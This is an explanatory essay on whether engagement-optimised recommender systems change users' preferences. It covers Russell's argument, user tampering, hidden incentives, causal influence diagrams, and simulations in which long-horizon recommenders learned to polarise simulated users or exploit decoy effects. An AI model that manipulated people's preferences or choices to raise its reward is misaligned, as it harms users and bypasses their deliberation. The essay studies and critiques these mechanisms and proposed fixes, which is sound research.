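# Do recommendation systems manipulate what people want?

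## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

A recommender system is software that selects a few items, such as posts, videos, songs, news stories or products, from a very large stock and orders them for a particular person. Recommenders fill the YouTube homepage, the TikTok feed and Amazon's search results. Companies train most of them to predict or raise *engagement*, which is use that the company can measure, such as clicks, watch time, shares and return visits. A recommender can raise engagement by finding what a person already likes or by changing what the person likes. The argument about manipulation concerns the second method. It often conflates the claim that recommendations change people with the claim that systems change people because doing so raises engagement, although the first can be true even if the second is false.

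### How a recommender works

Platforms keep most of their code private, but the basic design is known. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) reconstructs it from company blogs, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. Automated filters first remove items that break the platform's rules. A fast, rough model then cuts the rest to perhaps 500 candidates, because the slower, more accurate model that comes next could not run on everything. On YouTube, this step reduces billions of videos to hundreds or thousands, according to Google's guide for developers.

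For each candidate, the main model estimates how likely this person is to like it, comment on it, share it or linger over it. The platform multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the candidates by the total:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

In an invented example, a like is worth 1 and a share is worth 10. A post with a 10 per cent chance of a like and a 1 per cent chance of a share scores 0.2. A post with a 4 per cent chance of a like and a 5 per cent chance of a share scores 0.54, so it ranks higher even though fewer people would like it. The ranking therefore depends heavily on the weights. Company staff may set them by hand or let another algorithm tune them to raise an overall figure, such as the number of users who come back.

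X (2026), formerly Twitter, gives the same formula in the notes to its published code. Its model predicts fifteen actions, including liking a post, following its author and reporting it, and the weights on blocks, mutes and reports are negative. Thorburn and colleagues point out that no real platform ranks by engagement alone. The score usually has extra terms, such as a penalty for probable low-quality news. A last step reorders the list so that no single topic or author dominates. Even that step can serve engagement because, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), a monotonous feed may hold people's attention today but tire them over the longer term.

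Then people respond, and the company retrains its models on the responses. The new training data consist largely of reactions to items that the previous version of the system picked. Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021), writing for Facebook's research site, call this a feedback loop and say that it makes recommendations increasingly customised to people's tastes. In such a loop, the model may be estimating a person's stable tastes more accurately, or the person's tastes may be changing and the model adjusting to them. These two processes can look much the same in the platform's logs.

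### Russell's claim and a simpler explanation

The best-known version of the stronger claim comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in the book *Human Compatible* (2019). Russell argues that the winning strategy for an algorithm that maximises clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they like to click on. He reasons that a system earns more clicks from a person whose clicks it can predict, and that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. An algorithm that learns to modify its environment, here the user's mind, will therefore push people towards extreme views. Russell lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. The passage is about platforms as they already were when he wrote, though it ends by briefly considering what a really intelligent algorithm might do.

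Russell's later essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* repeats the mechanism without qualification but says only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation and extremism. Its source for the mechanism is a 2019 *Wired* article that Russell co-wrote.

In *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, posted in April 2021 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, zdgroff (2021) accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but doubted that current systems do. Making people more predictable is hard, zdgroff argued, so an algorithm's gain from doing it should be too small to detect among random noise and the much larger gain from showing people what they would click on anyway. A lasting change would also probably take many videos, and the clicks on those videos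 should affect the algorithm's reward far more than any change in the viewer.

Another user, reallyeli, gave zdgroff a simpler explanation, that the algorithm supplies extreme political content because people click on it. People may well become more extreme as a result and click on more of it, even if that change in them is no part of why the algorithm chose the content. A third user, nora, defended Russell, arguing that the pressure is real if preferences are malleable in this way and algorithms are strong enough to detect it.

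The discussion then got stuck on whether an algorithm can do anything "intentionally", until reallyeli dropped the word and asked whether training would still produce a system that served extreme content if that content did *not* make people's views more predictable. The guess was yes, because such content gets clicks straight away.

Nobody in the thread had data that could decide between the two accounts. Both predict feeds with plenty of extreme content, and both are compatible with viewers drifting towards it, so even proof that YouTube or Facebook had radicalised people would not settle the disagreement. The plainer account starts with an advantage because it requires only that the system pursue immediate clicks, while Russell's requires a training process that somehow registers how a recommendation affects a person's later clicks. Some training set-ups do create a formal incentive to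 influence those later clicks, so Russell's claim is possible, but this doesn't show that it is true of any given platform.

### Facts, habits and tastes

A *preference* is a person's disposition to choose one thing over another when the options and the information stay fixed. A recommender changes what somebody wants if it produces a *preference shift*, which is a change in preferences that outlasts the recommendation that caused it.

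Suppose a man watches football clips on the train to work, and his feed begins to mix in chess. He might learn from a clip that a chess club meets near his office, and join it. If he already liked chess and just didn't know where to play, he has only learned a fact. Or he might form a habit of tapping the chess clip at the top of the screen, when he would tap a football clip just as readily if it were there. Only a third case would clearly show that his taste has changed. Six months after he deletes the app, a friend offers him a ticket to either a football match or a chess tournament. He knows both games well and chooses the chess, though a year earlier he would have chosen the football.

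In each case he might type "chess openings" into a search box. A *request* is whatever a person explicitly asks a system for: a search, a follow, a subscription, a topic setting, a prompt. Requests are easy to count, but the same request can come from a fact, a habit or a taste, so a rise in chess searches is weak evidence about taste. Clicks are even weaker evidence. As *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues, a person may watch a video only because it was eye-catching and have no preference between it and the next one, and this cannot be distinguished from real liking using behavioural signals. *Agentic AI* (2026) describes how platforms nevertheless converged on dwell time (how long somebody looks at an item), completion, shares and comments as their main basis for inferring preference, partly because behaviour yields far more data than ratings do.

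The three cases are sometimes hard to tell apart. On the forum, Ozzie Gooen asked zdgroff whether a divided public's views on abortion count as preferences or as information, and there is no clear answer. Similarly, if the man had never seen a chess game and finds that he loves it, his taste may have changed, or he may have learned something about himself. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (2026) takes roughly the second view. It holds that people infer their own preferences from what they consume, and that whoever designs their exposure can speed up this discovery or manipulate their beliefs about what they like. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, define preference more broadly, to include any automatic process that brings about liking or disliking, so some habits would qualify. They also stress that behaviour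 often comes before the preference, so tapping on the train today may lead to a new taste later.

The narrower definition fits the dispute better, because Russell's claim, as zdgroff read it, is that algorithms change what people want even when their information stays the same. It is also harder to satisfy, because preferences change without a recommender too. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects decades of research showing that they shift with age, hunger, the wording of a question and having already made a choice. Measuring one group's preferences before and after it uses a recommender therefore shows very little unless a comparable group went without the recommendations.

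### When influence is manipulation

Manipulation is, roughly, influence that bypasses a person's deliberation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to machines using four tests: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people when doing so would increase the reward it receives in training. With too little data or too weak a model, it may never learn to do so. Intent is the test for whether a system reliably acts on such an incentive rather than influencing people by chance. A system has intent in this sense if one can understand it as planning how its behaviour affects some objective. Carroll and colleagues say explicitly that they make no claim about machine minds. One possible check is to change how the system's actions affect people and see whether its behaviour adapts to keep its influence.

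Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. When people are aware of the attempt, it is persuasion if they consent and coercion if they don't. Few people understand how a feed ranks posts, so by a loose standard nearly every recommender is covert. Harm is harder to determine because it requires a comparison with how the person would have fared otherwise. The result can depend on whether the alternative is a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's, or no platform at all. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a technical definition can't keep politics out of this choice. They think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, but leave open how the other tests should combine.

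In a 2026 Harvard Gazette interview, *‘Lately, my algorithm is trash’*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein prefers to define manipulation by a single criterion, as influence that "fails to respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". It typically exploits missing information or a bias such as short-term thinking. *Defining Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) uses the same idea to distinguish manipulation from coercion and deception. Recommendations are not inherently manipulative by this criterion, and Sunstein is glad when an algorithm tells him about a new book on constitutional law.

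Sunstein's definition doesn't require that the influencer gain anything or that the influence cause lasting change. Manipulation and preference shifts need separate evidence, because either can happen without the other. A misleading headline that wins one regretted click can be manipulation under this definition, even if the reader's preferences stay the same. A person can also come to love chess through open and thoughtful exposure, which changes their preferences without manipulating them.

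### Four questions

The stronger claim, that systems change people because it pays, needs a yes to each of these:

1. Do recommendations change what people choose?
2. Does the change last?
3. Does the lasting change raise engagement?
4. Did training select the recommendations because they have that effect?

It is easy to show that a platform changes what people do. If it makes its "like" button bigger, more people press it, and nobody supposes that the people themselves have changed. Heavy exposure to a topic may have even less effect. A 17-year-old whose feed had filled up with posts about prom told Emily Weinstein, an education researcher, that it did not really change how she felt about prom; she wanted to see something else. She is only one teenager and could be mistaken about herself, but her account shows why counting what appeared on someone's screen is no substitute for measuring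 how the person changed.

Answering the second question requires stopping the recommendations. zdgroff sketched an experiment that would expose one group to a recommender and not the other, then put both in the same environment and compare them. A null result would not necessarily mean that the recommender had no effect. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) suggest in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* that effects could be small for most people and large for a few, or could build up only over a long period. A short study that reports an average would miss both kinds of effect.

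A lasting change in what someone wants may not benefit the platform, so the third question is separate from the second. The man on the train may come to love chess so much that he buys a board and deletes the app. To show that a shift raises engagement, a study has to compare later platform use between people whose preferences changed and people whose preferences didn't.

The fourth question is how the system came to behave as it does, which measurements of users alone cannot answer. If a recommender picked items for their immediate clicks and people changed as a by-product, the shift is *incidental*, even if the company profits from it. A shift is *incentivised* only if training favoured it because it raised the system's later score. In the forum thread that zdgroff started, reallyeli proposed a test that bears on this difference, in which the algorithm chooses between an item that many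 people will click and one that fewer will click but that polarises those who do. Optimising only for the next click would not favour the second. Nobody knew whether such an item existed naturally, and a platform would have to give researchers access to run the test.

Stray and colleagues propose to study a feedback loop with three links: what people engage with affects what the recommender shows, what it shows affects what they think, and what they think affects what they engage with. By 2023, studies had found each link in at least some setting, often with small effects, but no study of real users had measured all three consistently enough to demonstrate the whole loop. Demonstrating it would be a large step towards answering the first three questions but would leave the fourth unanswered, because reallyeli's plain click-chasing algorithm produces the same loop.

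Whether the person would object to the change is a further question, about values. Franklin and colleagues emphasise that people have preferences about their own preferences and about how they acquire them. A student may want a system to make her keener on mathematics, while someone else may be dismayed to find that an app has given him a taste for gossip. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users beforehand, for example, how much time they would want to spend on Facebook next month, and asking them after a change whether they approve of it. The second answer is less trustworthy because the person giving it has already been changed.

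## Why training for engagement can reward changing the user

A recommender may shift someone's tastes as a side effect, or because its training rewards the shift. Training that counts only the person's next response doesn't reward changing what they will like next month. When training counts a whole month of responses, a recommender can score higher by changing the person's tastes so that they respond more to later recommendations.

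### Users who can change

Researchers usually model recommendation as a repeated decision. At step t, a person is in some state, zₜ, which includes their tastes, beliefs, mood and anything else that affects their response. The recommender shows an item, aₜ, and the person responds with rₜ, which might be 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The person may then move to a new state, zₜ₊₁. A transition rule, P(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ), gives the probability of each new state, given the current state and the item shown. If the item doesn't affect these probabilities, recommendations can't change the person, so training can't reward changing them.

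A recommender can't directly observe people's opinions, and two people with identical click histories may respond differently to the next item because they clicked for different reasons. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) therefore models people's opinions as a separate hidden variable, which recommendations can change and which affects later clicks. The paper calls it *user tampering* when a system learns to increase clicks by changing those opinions.

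A *myopic system* picks the item with the highest expected rₜ and looks no further. A *long-horizon system* maximises the expected total over many steps:

score = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

A system trained to maximize engagement over time usually uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns which ones lead to more reward over time. Many designs have no fixed end point and instead give later rewards less weight, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that the score is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. Setting γ to 0 makes the system myopic, meaning that only the immediate reward r₁ counts.

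Changing users can raise total engagement because people engage more in some states than in others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) suggest two reasons for this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. A platform may have more content for some preferences than for others, and people with a strong taste for one kind of content may engage more than people with mild tastes. Russell's point about predictable users would be a third reason.

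### A worked example

Suppose a platform has two kinds of item. People click A with probability 0.5, whatever has happened before. They click B with probability 0.4 at first, but each time a person is shown B, there is a 0.1 chance that their probability of clicking it rises to 0.8 and stays there.

A myopic system that knows these numbers shows A every time and collects an average of 10 clicks over 20 steps. If a system always shows B instead, the person is still in the original state at the t-th showing with probability 0.9ᵗ⁻¹, so the chance of a click is 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.9ᵗ⁻¹. Adding these probabilities over n showings gives an expected total of 0.8n − 4(1 − 0.9ⁿ) clicks.

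| Steps | People moved by B | Clicks if always A | Clicks if always B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 34% | 2.00 | 1.82 |
| 6 | 47% | 3.00 | 2.93 |
| 7 | 52% | 3.50 | 3.51 |
| 20 | 88% | 10.00 | 12.49 |

B trails for the first six steps and moves ahead on the seventh. A system that learns to maximise the 20-step total will therefore favour B, and nearly nine in ten of its users will end up with a new taste, although nobody set that as a goal. The discounted score gives the same result for any γ above about 0.77.

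If people instead click B with probability 0.55 from the start, the myopic system also shows B, because 0.55 is higher than 0.5. Its users change exactly as fast as before, and the platform benefits from the change, getting about 13.8 clicks in 20 steps. But the later clicks did not affect the system's choice, so the shift is incidental. This version illustrates the explanation that reallyeli gave for extreme content in the forum thread, and the first version, with 0.4, illustrates the test that reallyeli proposed.

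A long-horizon system would also show B in the second version, so the two systems' feeds would look the same. The systems behave differently only when the item that changes people gets fewer clicks today. The sign of an incentivised shift is therefore that the system gives up immediate engagement for more engagement later.

This sign can mislead in both directions. A system may show a less clickable item to learn how people respond to it or to break up a monotonous feed, and neither requires anyone's tastes to change. A long-horizon system may also have a strong incentive to change people without ever needing to give up a click. A better check would also alter the transition rule. If B stopped changing people, a long-horizon system in the first version would return to A after retraining, while in the second it would keep showing B.

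### What the argument needs

The result in the first version holds only if B is likely enough to change the user's taste and the change lasts long enough. If each showing of B had a 1 in 100 chance of changing it, instead of 1 in 10, always showing B would get about 8.7 clicks in 20 steps, fewer than always showing A would get. If the new taste wore off after three steps, each showing of B would lose 0.1 of a click immediately and gain only 0.1 × 3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of a click later, so showing B wouldn't be worthwhile over any horizon.

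Even with malleable users and a long horizon, training has to link later clicks to the earlier recommendation. zdgroff doubted that it could, because the gain would disappear in random noise. The noise is large, since a person who sees A 20 times will click 10 times on average, but totals of 8 or 12 are ordinary. If changing tastes added only 0.01 clicks per person over 20 steps, a comparison of two groups would need about 400,000 people in each for the gain to be twice its standard error. But a large platform has that many users. zdgroff's objection is therefore more convincing for a learner that must trace the gain to single recommendations than for a process that compares whole versions of a recommender on large groups.

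The system must also explore enough to find the gain. If it shows only A, it gets no data on the effect of B. A would still look better after one or two showings of B to each person, because B's average click rate is 0.40 on the first showing and 0.44 on the second, and doesn't overtake A's until the fourth. The system has to keep showing B to the same people, or learn from the records of another system that did.

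Exploration can change people under a myopic system too. In the first version, a few trial showings of B will shift some users' preferences toward it. If the system tracks individual users, it will then record that these people click B most of the time and keep showing it to them. The shift is incidental because the trials were only for gathering information.

### Tastes that feed on themselves

The example above fixes in advance how far a person can move. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) drops that limit. It represents a person's interest in an item as a number, μ, which is positive for liking and negative for dislike. Typically, clicking on the item raises μ and ignoring it when it is shown lowers μ, which changes the odds of the next click. The paper calls a person's interests *degenerate* if their distance from the starting point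 grows without bound. Degeneration is weak if interests keep reaching new extremes but may move back toward the starting point in between, and strong if the distance goes to infinity.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, when a system keeps showing an item indefinitely, interest in it degenerates under fairly mild conditions. For weak degeneration, interest above some threshold must always have some chance of rising, and interest below it some chance of falling. Strong degeneration also requires that each change be limited in size and that extreme interests grow more extreme, on average, by at least some fixed amount per step. None of these conditions involves the recommender's objective. If people's interests meet them, even a recommender that picks items at random will make those interests degenerate, though slowly.

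The choice of recommender affects how quickly a person's interests change. In a simulation with 100 items, Jiang and colleagues compared several rules for choosing five to show. Random choice changed interests most slowly. Showing the five items that the person currently liked most, which is roughly what a perfectly informed myopic system would do, was faster. The fastest rule by far ignored current interests and chose the items whose clicks raised interest the most, which also maximises clicks in the long run. This rule selects items for their effect on the person's interests, whereas the myopic rule changes interests by showing people what they already like.

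Random exploration, which people often suggest as a cure for narrow feeds, had a mixed effect. Adding a little noise to the rule based on current interests sped up degeneration because it uncovered items with a stronger pull, while adding more noise slowed degeneration. A steady supply of new items protects more reliably, since the system can then limit how often any one item appears.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, reach an even starker result. In their model, a person's preferences p and an item q are arrows of length one, and the person's liking for the item is p·q, which runs from −1 to 1. After each recommendation the preferences turn towards an item the person likes and away from one they dislike:

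new p ∝ p + η(p·q)q

Here η sets how impressionable the person is. Suppose η is 0.1 and the person barely likes an item, with p·q at 0.1. If the system shows that item every time, p·q reaches 0.56 after 20 showings and exceeds 0.99 after 50. Repeating any item the person likes at all keeps total engagement within a constant amount of the highest possible, however long the process runs. If people worked this way, a large shift in taste would not be evidence that the system had planned it, because a very crude system could produce the same shift.

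Both models assume that liking something makes a person like it more, whereas boredom has the opposite effect. In a simpler version that Jiang and colleagues analyse, interest follows μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b. When k is positive, interest moves exponentially away from −b/k unless it starts exactly there. When k lies between −2 and 0, it settles at that value. Only measurements on people can show which case applies to somebody watching videos, and the answer may well differ between political news and cookery.

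### How selection can undo myopia

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that training a recommender only for the next click is not a reliable way to remove the incentive that long horizons can create. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is the paper's term for a change that a system causes in its own future inputs. A recommender could cause one by changing its users' tastes, or by driving away users whose clicks are hard to predict.

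They distinguish between an incentive that exists and one that a learner will act on. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *hidden* if the learner would not come to favour the behaviour even with unlimited capacity and training, and *revealed* if it would. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. In the first version of the worked example, the incentive to show B is present but hidden for a myopic system.

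A second, outer layer of training can reveal it. Krueger and colleagues mainly used population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and at intervals replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Suppose two myopic recommenders are in such a population, and one happens to show B because of its starting point. If the outer layer compares them after 5 steps, the one that shows A leads by 2.5 clicks to 2.4 and is kept. If it compares them after 20 steps, the one that shows B leads by 12.5 to 10, and the outer layer copies it, even though neither recommender ever received credit for later clicks.

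To see whether this happens in practice, Krueger and colleagues built environments so simple that they could expect a learner to pursue any revealed incentive. In one, the learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Cooperating lowers its current reward by half a point and raises its next reward by a full point, so it averages 0 per step if it always cooperates and −0.5 if it always defects. A learner that maximizes only its current reward should defect, and ordinary myopic learners almost always did. Under population-based training they often cooperated, especially in large populations with short intervals between rounds of copying.

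Some cooperation appeared even when the outer layer looked at a single step, which the longer horizon can't explain. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happened because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a moment ago and is receiving the benefit, which makes cooperation look better than it is. They found the same effect without an outer layer in Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience. With no weight on the future, Q-learning still ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, though only after they had given it a favourable starting point.

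Their proposed fix, *context swapping*, rotates learners through copies of the environment so that each rarely benefits from its own earlier actions. It removed most of the unwanted cooperation in the simple tests but did not work in their simulated news recommender.

These are toy environments, and they show only that myopic training can fail to prevent a recommender from learning to change its users. But the mechanism isn't specific to population-based training. Any procedure that tries several versions of a recommender for some weeks and keeps the one with the most engagement has the same structure, even if the people running it think of every version as a plain click predictor. How much this matters depends on whether the versions change people differently, and whether the trial is long enough for that difference to affect total engagement.

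### Tracing the incentive in a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to look for such incentives before anyone trains a system. A *causal influence diagram* has one node for the system's decision, one or more for its score, and others for the relevant parts of the world, with arrows showing causal influence. The system has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable, such as a user's opinions, if it could change its expected score by influencing that variable, independently of the decision's other effects. The paper proves that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to the score. For a recommender that maximises clicks, one chain runs from the posts it shows, through the user's later opinions, to the clicks.

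"Allows" here means only that some set of numbers consistent with the arrows would create the incentive. The same pattern of arrows fits the worked example over 3 steps, where A is the better choice, and over 20 steps, where B is. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't compare the strength of different incentives and that it requires knowing the causal relationships in the first place. The method also excludes side effects by design, so a system can change everybody who uses it even if its diagram shows no control incentive.

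The diagram suggests that designers could reward the clicks that a separate model predicts for the user as they originally were, rather than real clicks. Changing the user's opinions would then not affect the score. In the first version of the worked example, the model would keep rating B at 0.4, so the system would stay with A. Everitt and colleagues warn that the predictions must not include the effects of earlier posts, and suggest training the model on how people respond to posts offered individually.

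*Discovering Agents* (2022) disputes the conclusion that this design is safe. On one plausible reading, the redesigned recommender would still adapt its behaviour if the way people respond to influence changed, and that counts as influencing them in a goal-directed way. A diagram of fixed arrows leaves out how the parts of the system adjust to one another. According to *Discovering Agents*, such a diagram is reliable only if the decision rule is the only part that adjusts. A click model that engineers keep retraining on users' latest behaviour is an obvious worry, because it would adjust too.

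### Removing the incentive, and the cost

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns the redesign into a general method. It calls part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. Political beliefs are an example, since it may be wrong for a company to rank them at all. The method scores an action by the reward it would bring if the delicate part developed as it would under some default behaviour. Effects that don't pass through the delicate part still count, so a recommender can be rewarded for winning a user's loyalty with good service but not for reshaping their tastes.

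The designers have to estimate what would have happened by default. They can simulate a recommender they trust, assume a rule for how tastes normally evolve, or freeze tastes at their present value. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the last option with a program that must reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person blocks the short path. An ordinary reward-maximiser pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points, while a path-specific one takes the long way round and collects 1. If the person falls in for some other reason, the path-specific program takes the short path. Similarly, a path-specific recommender would not show B to create a taste for it, but would show B to someone who had acquired the taste elsewhere.

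This restraint reduces engagement. In the first version of the worked example, the platform would lose a fifth of its clicks (2.5 of 12.5). The method also requires knowledge that platforms may not have. The designers need a causal graph of how recommendations, tastes and clicks affect one another, and they must be able to observe tastes at least partly. For effects over more than one step, experiments alone can't identify the quantity that the method optimises, so the designers must rely on a simulation or further assumptions. They also have to decide which parts of a person are delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical decision.

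Even a perfect implementation wouldn't prevent incidental shifts. With B's first click rate at 0.55, a system that scores people by their frozen tastes still prefers B, and after 20 showings 88 per cent of them have changed. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method is safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that incidental influence seldom does harm. They give the example of a person for whom the most interesting content also happens to be radicalising. In their simulation, the method slowed the drift in users' preferences but didn't stop it. They think political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically while others try to influence them from many directions, but they admit that stability is much easier to disprove than to prove.

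Other proposals limit preference shifts directly. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues would penalise a recommender for moving people's preferences away from where random recommendations would have taken them. Dean and Morgenstern replace engagement as the objective with closeness to the person's original preferences. They show that if the available content is varied enough, a suitable mix of items can keep those preferences nearly constant. Both proposals would limit incidental shifts as well as incentivised ones, but they would also limit changes that people want.

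Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object to this whole approach because no causal diagram distinguishes welcome changes from unwelcome ones. They propose that a system learn what people want their tastes to become and ask permission before showing them something likely to change those tastes, much as film ratings warn viewers. They concede that a recommender could respond by influencing those higher-order wishes instead. In the model, such wishes are another part of zₜ, so a long-horizon system that needs a person's consent to change their tastes can gain by making them more willing to give it.

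## What simulated users show

A causal diagram can show that an incentive to change people is possible, but not whether an ordinary learning algorithm would learn to act on it. Researchers have tested this on simulated users. In a simulation they can read each user's preferences directly, which no platform can do, and they can let a recommender manipulate users without hurting anyone. But they also have to write the rule for how the users change.

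### A recommender that learned to polarise

Kasirzadeh and Evans, who coined the term *user tampering*, simulated a small political feed. The recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, each time choosing a post from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and its reward depends on clicks. The five simulated users differ in how likely they are to click each kind of post. The "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 0.4 chance of clicking a left-wing post and a 0.1 chance of clicking a centrist or a right-wing one.

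Partisan users change only when they see a post from the opposing side, which makes them more likely to click posts from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75. This greatly simplifies a finding by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation.

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender by Q-learning. With left-wing users, it learned a three-phase strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the run, it mostly showed centrist and left-wing posts and identified the type of user from the clicks. In the second quarter, it mainly showed right-wing posts, which these users seldom clicked. In the second half, it switched to left-wing posts, which they now clicked more than they would have at the start. With right-wing users, it followed the same strategy with left and right reversed. The centrist, whom no post could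 polarise, got a feed close to his original tastes.

A rough calculation for the strong-left user shows how this can increase total clicks. Each right-wing post in the second quarter loses about 0.3 of a click, so the phase loses a little over 2. Each of the last 15 posts can then bring up to 0.35 of a click more than before, or up to about 5 more in total. Giving up immediate clicks for later ones is the sign of an incentivised shift.

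But the strategy's advantage was small. A crude rule that recommended at random for the first third of the run, then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned similar totals. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because repeated retraining kept leading to the polarising strategy, even though a much less polarising one was nearly as good. This result also seems to answer zdgroff's doubt that an algorithm could detect such a small gain.

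That answer is weaker than it looks, because basic Q-learning, with enough training, provably converges on the best strategy, even if that strategy is only slightly better than the others. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose it for that reason. Deep Q-learning uses neural networks, and they consider it more practical for large platforms. They acknowledge that it might have settled on a good and harmless strategy instead.

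*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022), a master's thesis that builds on this work, examines a different danger. Sparr designed rewards to encourage recommenders to manipulate users' political beliefs to serve the operator's purpose, not just to increase engagement. Sparr says the thesis is not meant to prove that this is happening now, or even that current systems could do it.

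### Tastes on a circle

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll and colleagues, who include Russell, built a richer simulation. Every taste and every item is a point on a circle. Engagement is the cosine of the angle between the two and, like liking in Dean and Morgenstern's model, runs from −1 to 1. The user picks an item from the feed according to

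P(item) ∝ (item's share of the feed) × exp(β × engagement)

where β measures how consistently people follow their tastes. If β were 0, they would pick at random from whatever the feed contained.

The rule for how users' preferences change adapts an economic theory by Douglas Bernheim and colleagues in which people partly choose their own preferences. Users move towards tastes they expect the feed to satisfy, but they give a weight of 0.9 to how much they would enjoy the resulting choices with their present tastes. They also overestimate how far future feeds will resemble the current one, because the model cubes each item's share. If half of today's feed is chess, a quarter football and a quarter cookery, they expect tomorrow's to be 80 per cent chess.

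Carroll and colleagues then made two regions of taste more rewarding for a recommender by having β peak at 1 around 80° and at 4 around 270°. People with those tastes choose less randomly and engage more, which builds in Russell's premise about predictable users. The simulated users start around 130°, much closer to the lower peak.

Two recommenders trained to serve these users differed only in their discount factor, which was 0 for the myopic system and 0.99 for the long-horizon one. The long-horizon system got more engagement, 7.49 against 5.71, by driving users far from their starting point and concentrating them in one region. The myopic system pushed them the same way, but less strongly.

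Engagement alone can't reveal such a change, since people who have come to like what they get will engage with it. Carroll and colleagues therefore scored the same chosen items again using two other sets of preferences. The first is each user's initial preferences, a baseline they call very crude because people change their minds for many good reasons. The second is the preferences the user would have developed under a random feed. Ideally, they would use the preferences of someone who could see and absorb all the available content and so had full control over how their tastes developed. Nobody can collect data on such a person, but a random feed at least removes the recommender's influence over what people see.

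They also trained versions of both systems with a penalty for departing from the two baselines. If E stands for engagement, the penalised score is

E(current) − ν₁ × [E(current) − E(initial)] − ν₂ × [E(current) − E(random feed)]

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalties. Carroll and colleagues gave the three kinds of engagement equal weight. This amounts to setting both penalties at one third, and the score is then the plain average of the three. The results, averaged over 1,000 runs, were:

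| Recommender | Judged by current tastes | Judged by initial tastes | Judged by random-feed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The −0.08 means that, judged by their original preferences, users would on average have been indifferent to what the long-horizon system got them to choose. The two unpenalised systems differ only in how they value the future, so the gap between −0.08 and 1.99 is good evidence of an incentivised shift in this small simulated world. But the myopic system's score also falls steeply, from 5.71 to 1.99, when its users' choices are judged by their original preferences. That drop is about half the size of the long-horizon system's, even though the myopic system has no incentive to change anyone.

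The penalty removed most of the long-horizon system's effect and reduced its engagement by about 30 per cent. Oddly, the penalised system's choices suited the users' initial tastes (6.21) better than their current ones (5.28). Two thirds of its score came from matching tastes the users no longer had or would have had under another feed.

### Clicks without liking, and liking that wears off

In some simulations, problems appear even when the recommender does no long-term planning. In *Understanding or Manipulation*, Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2024) ask whether newer recommenders get more clicks because they understand people better or because they exploit the way people make choices. They define a user's initial preference for an item as the chance of a click when the item appears alone, then measure what share of all clicks goes to the user's initial favourites. If a new system raises the click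 rate while that share falls, better understanding probably doesn't explain the extra clicks.

One of their examples uses a decoy, which is an option that makes a similar but better one look attractive. A traveller chooses between a fast, expensive ride and a slow, cheap one, and prefers the fast ride when each appears alone. The decoy is a third ride that is even slower than the cheap one and costs more. When the list puts the cheap ride and the decoy at the top, the average click rate rises only from 25.6 to 26.4 per cent, but the fast ride's share of the clicks falls from 50 to 24 per cent, even though the traveller's tastes haven't changed. A myopic system could learn to do this because it increases clicks immediately.

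In four simulated settings, two of which used models built from real data, Zhu and colleagues found that a high click rate did not necessarily mean a recommender had better captured users' initial preferences. The results depended heavily on the training data, especially for more powerful models. This suggests that a recommender trained on an earlier system's logs can learn to exploit users in the same ways.

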